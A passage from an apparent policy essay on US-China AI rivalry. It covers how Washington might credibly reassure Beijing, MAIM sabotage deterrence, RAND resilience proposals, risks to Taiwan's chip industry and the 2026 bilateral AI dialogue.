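In Patell and Guest's model, an American promise not to dominate China holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating China and lose 30 in reputation by breaking its promise. It would make the promise, wait until it had the AI, and then break the promise for a net gain of 70. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so Beijing could not tell the two apart.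 For the promise to hold, the penalty would have to be at least 100. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not help, because an aggressive government would also pay to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

Patell and Guest think several modest measures might together provide some reassurance:

- Diplomats could keep repeating American assurances, which would give Beijing regular evidence about whether intentions had changed.
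- AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how a model should behave.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the government could limit who may use models without these safeguards.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. It could also demand more information about covert operations and secret weapons programmes that use AI.

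They also discuss three stronger mechanisms, which they consider speculative. The first is escrow, in which the United States would put valuable assets under someone else's control and lose them if it broke its promise. For example, it could keep large numbers of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. But a sufficiently powerful United States might be able to retake the chips by force.

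"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. China would have to verify that the restriction worked and that the United States had no unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Under "automatic degradation", important American systems would shut down if sensors detected an American first strike. An enemy might try to disable those systems by faking evidence of a strike. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits today.

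Weaker measures could still be useful because Beijing is uncertain about the danger. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 60% chance that Washington would then trample China. The combined risk is 15%. If American assurances reduced the 60% to 30%, the combined risk would fall to 7.5% and L would halve. In the third case of the worked example, r would then have to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.25 before Beijing attacked. The assurances would only have to last until China caught up.

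Taiwan poses a particular problem for these proposals. Beijing considers the island part of China, so it might regard American help in defending Taiwan as a violation of Chinese sovereignty. An AI model instructed to respect sovereignty would need a position on that dispute. Even if China's leaders believed the United States would let their government survive, they could still fear that a stronger United States would recognise Taiwan as a state.

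A narrower promise about Taiwan, like the American assurances of 1962 and 1999, would address that fear more directly. The United States could repeat that it does not support Taiwanese independence, but it would have to avoid suggesting that it had abandoned the island, because that would raise q(now).

Beijing may also misread reassurance. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Americans meant to show restraint, but the Chinese team thought the carrier had moved to a safer position from which to attack. Swaine also finds mixed messages in the 2026 National Defense Strategy, which denies any wish to "dominate" or "strangle" China but calls for a strong defence against it along the first island chain.

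### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage would deter each country from seeking AI dominance. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to missiles. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. MAIM's proponents think states will behave this way anyway, and that governments should make the arrangement more stable.

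Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has ASI (about 70%).
- If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (about 60%).
- The United States will then back down and not risk a world war (about 60%).

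Multiplied together, these probabilities give about a 25% chance that MAIM will work as its proponents describe. The first two alone give a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone can take Chinese fear of American AI very seriously without predicting an invasion of Taiwan. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ranges from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions high above the United States, but it doesn't include an attack on Taiwan. He mentions Taiwan mainly to say that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if war had already broken out over the island.

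MAIM would have mixed effects on Taiwan. Sabotage would give Beijing an alternative to invasion, but it could also start a war between the United States and China, and Taiwan would be an obvious place for it to spread.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know exactly when to strike, because AI improves in many small steps. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a mistake could start the war that the threats were meant to prevent. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, and that a country could make its limits clear by starting with small acts of sabotage.

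Mazarr also objects to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because both sides could retaliate after an attack, not because both kept threatening to strike first. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each to make itself hard to cripple. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of "profound strategic disadvantage" approaching. If China's leaders agree, threatening sabotage could create a fear they do not yet have.

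### Making an attack less useful

In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States focus on preparing to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever gets it first and however quickly. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They do not propose trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

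Greater resilience would reduce r if it covered the whole supply chain. Karl Mueller warns in Kreps and colleagues' collection that partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can choose whatever remains weak. Better-protected American data centres could therefore make Taiwan's chip factories a more attractive target. Resilience against this danger requires packaging plants outside Taiwan and spare capacity in allied countries, as well as better protection for data centres.

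China could also adopt a rideout strategy, which might make the United States safer. If the Chinese government were confident that its nuclear forces and command networks would survive an American breakthrough, its L would be smaller. Washington would then have to accept that it could not disarm China, which some Americans would find hard.

Mueller's chapter sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI development into three groups, and each changes a different part of the formula:

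- "Protect and preempt" means making an attack less likely to work, through defences, concealment and spare capacity. For AI facilities this reduces r, and for Taiwan itself it reduces q. It can also include striking the enemy's weapons first, which could start a major war.
- "Threaten and respond" means making an attack more costly, which raises C.
- "Reassure and reward" means making peace more attractive, which reduces L or gives China benefits that it would lose in a war.

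These approaches can conflict. A country cannot fully protect its AI industry and also reassure a rival by leaving that industry exposed. Sharing technology may make the rival less suspicious but also stronger. Building the forces needed to punish an attack can also look like preparing to start one.

Threats of retaliation work better against some attacks than others. An invasion of Taiwan would leave no doubt about who was responsible, so Beijing would mainly ask whether Washington was willing to fight. If hackers disabled TSMC's packaging plants, Washington might not be able to prove who had done it. Threatening only to damage Chinese AI in return may not be enough either, because Beijing might accept that loss to inflict a larger one on the United States. Mueller compares this to a losing chess player who might gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

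Mueller recommends three first steps for the United States: look for its most dangerous vulnerabilities, including the less obvious ones; discuss shared risks with China; and, while it leads the race, avoid overselling what AGI could do in war. The last step would take little effort and reduce L directly, but he admits that the government has less influence here than companies, which exaggerate to attract investors. Washington can at least control what its own officials say, though it cannot stop analysts such as Stokes from discussing strikes on Chinese data centres.

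### What the US-China AI dialogue covers

Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held talks on AI before the leaders' next meeting in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). In September the two governments formally established the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

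*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of AI. Each could use the new channel to warn the other of a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

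None of this directly addresses the fear that the United States will pull permanently ahead. The announced topics do not include Taiwan, the size of the American lead, the supply of chips or what either country would do with AGI. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington will discuss accidents but not bargain over its advantage.

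The incident channel could still help in a crisis. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese military network during an exercise near Taiwan, Beijing might think an American attack had begun. A quick explanation could prevent a dangerous response if Beijing believed it. Sharing test methods could also help Chinese officials judge American models more accurately. That would calm them if they had overestimated the American lead but alarm them if they had underestimated it.

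The talks may matter more for the agreements they make possible later. Patell and Guest think diplomacy alone is weak evidence of restraint, because a government can talk without giving anything up. But they also think governments need regular contact to negotiate and monitor stronger commitments. The two governments could use the dialogue to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command, or promises not to sabotage each other's data centres. An agreement on chips would be harder, since Washington would have to decide how much of its lead to give up for a lower risk of war.
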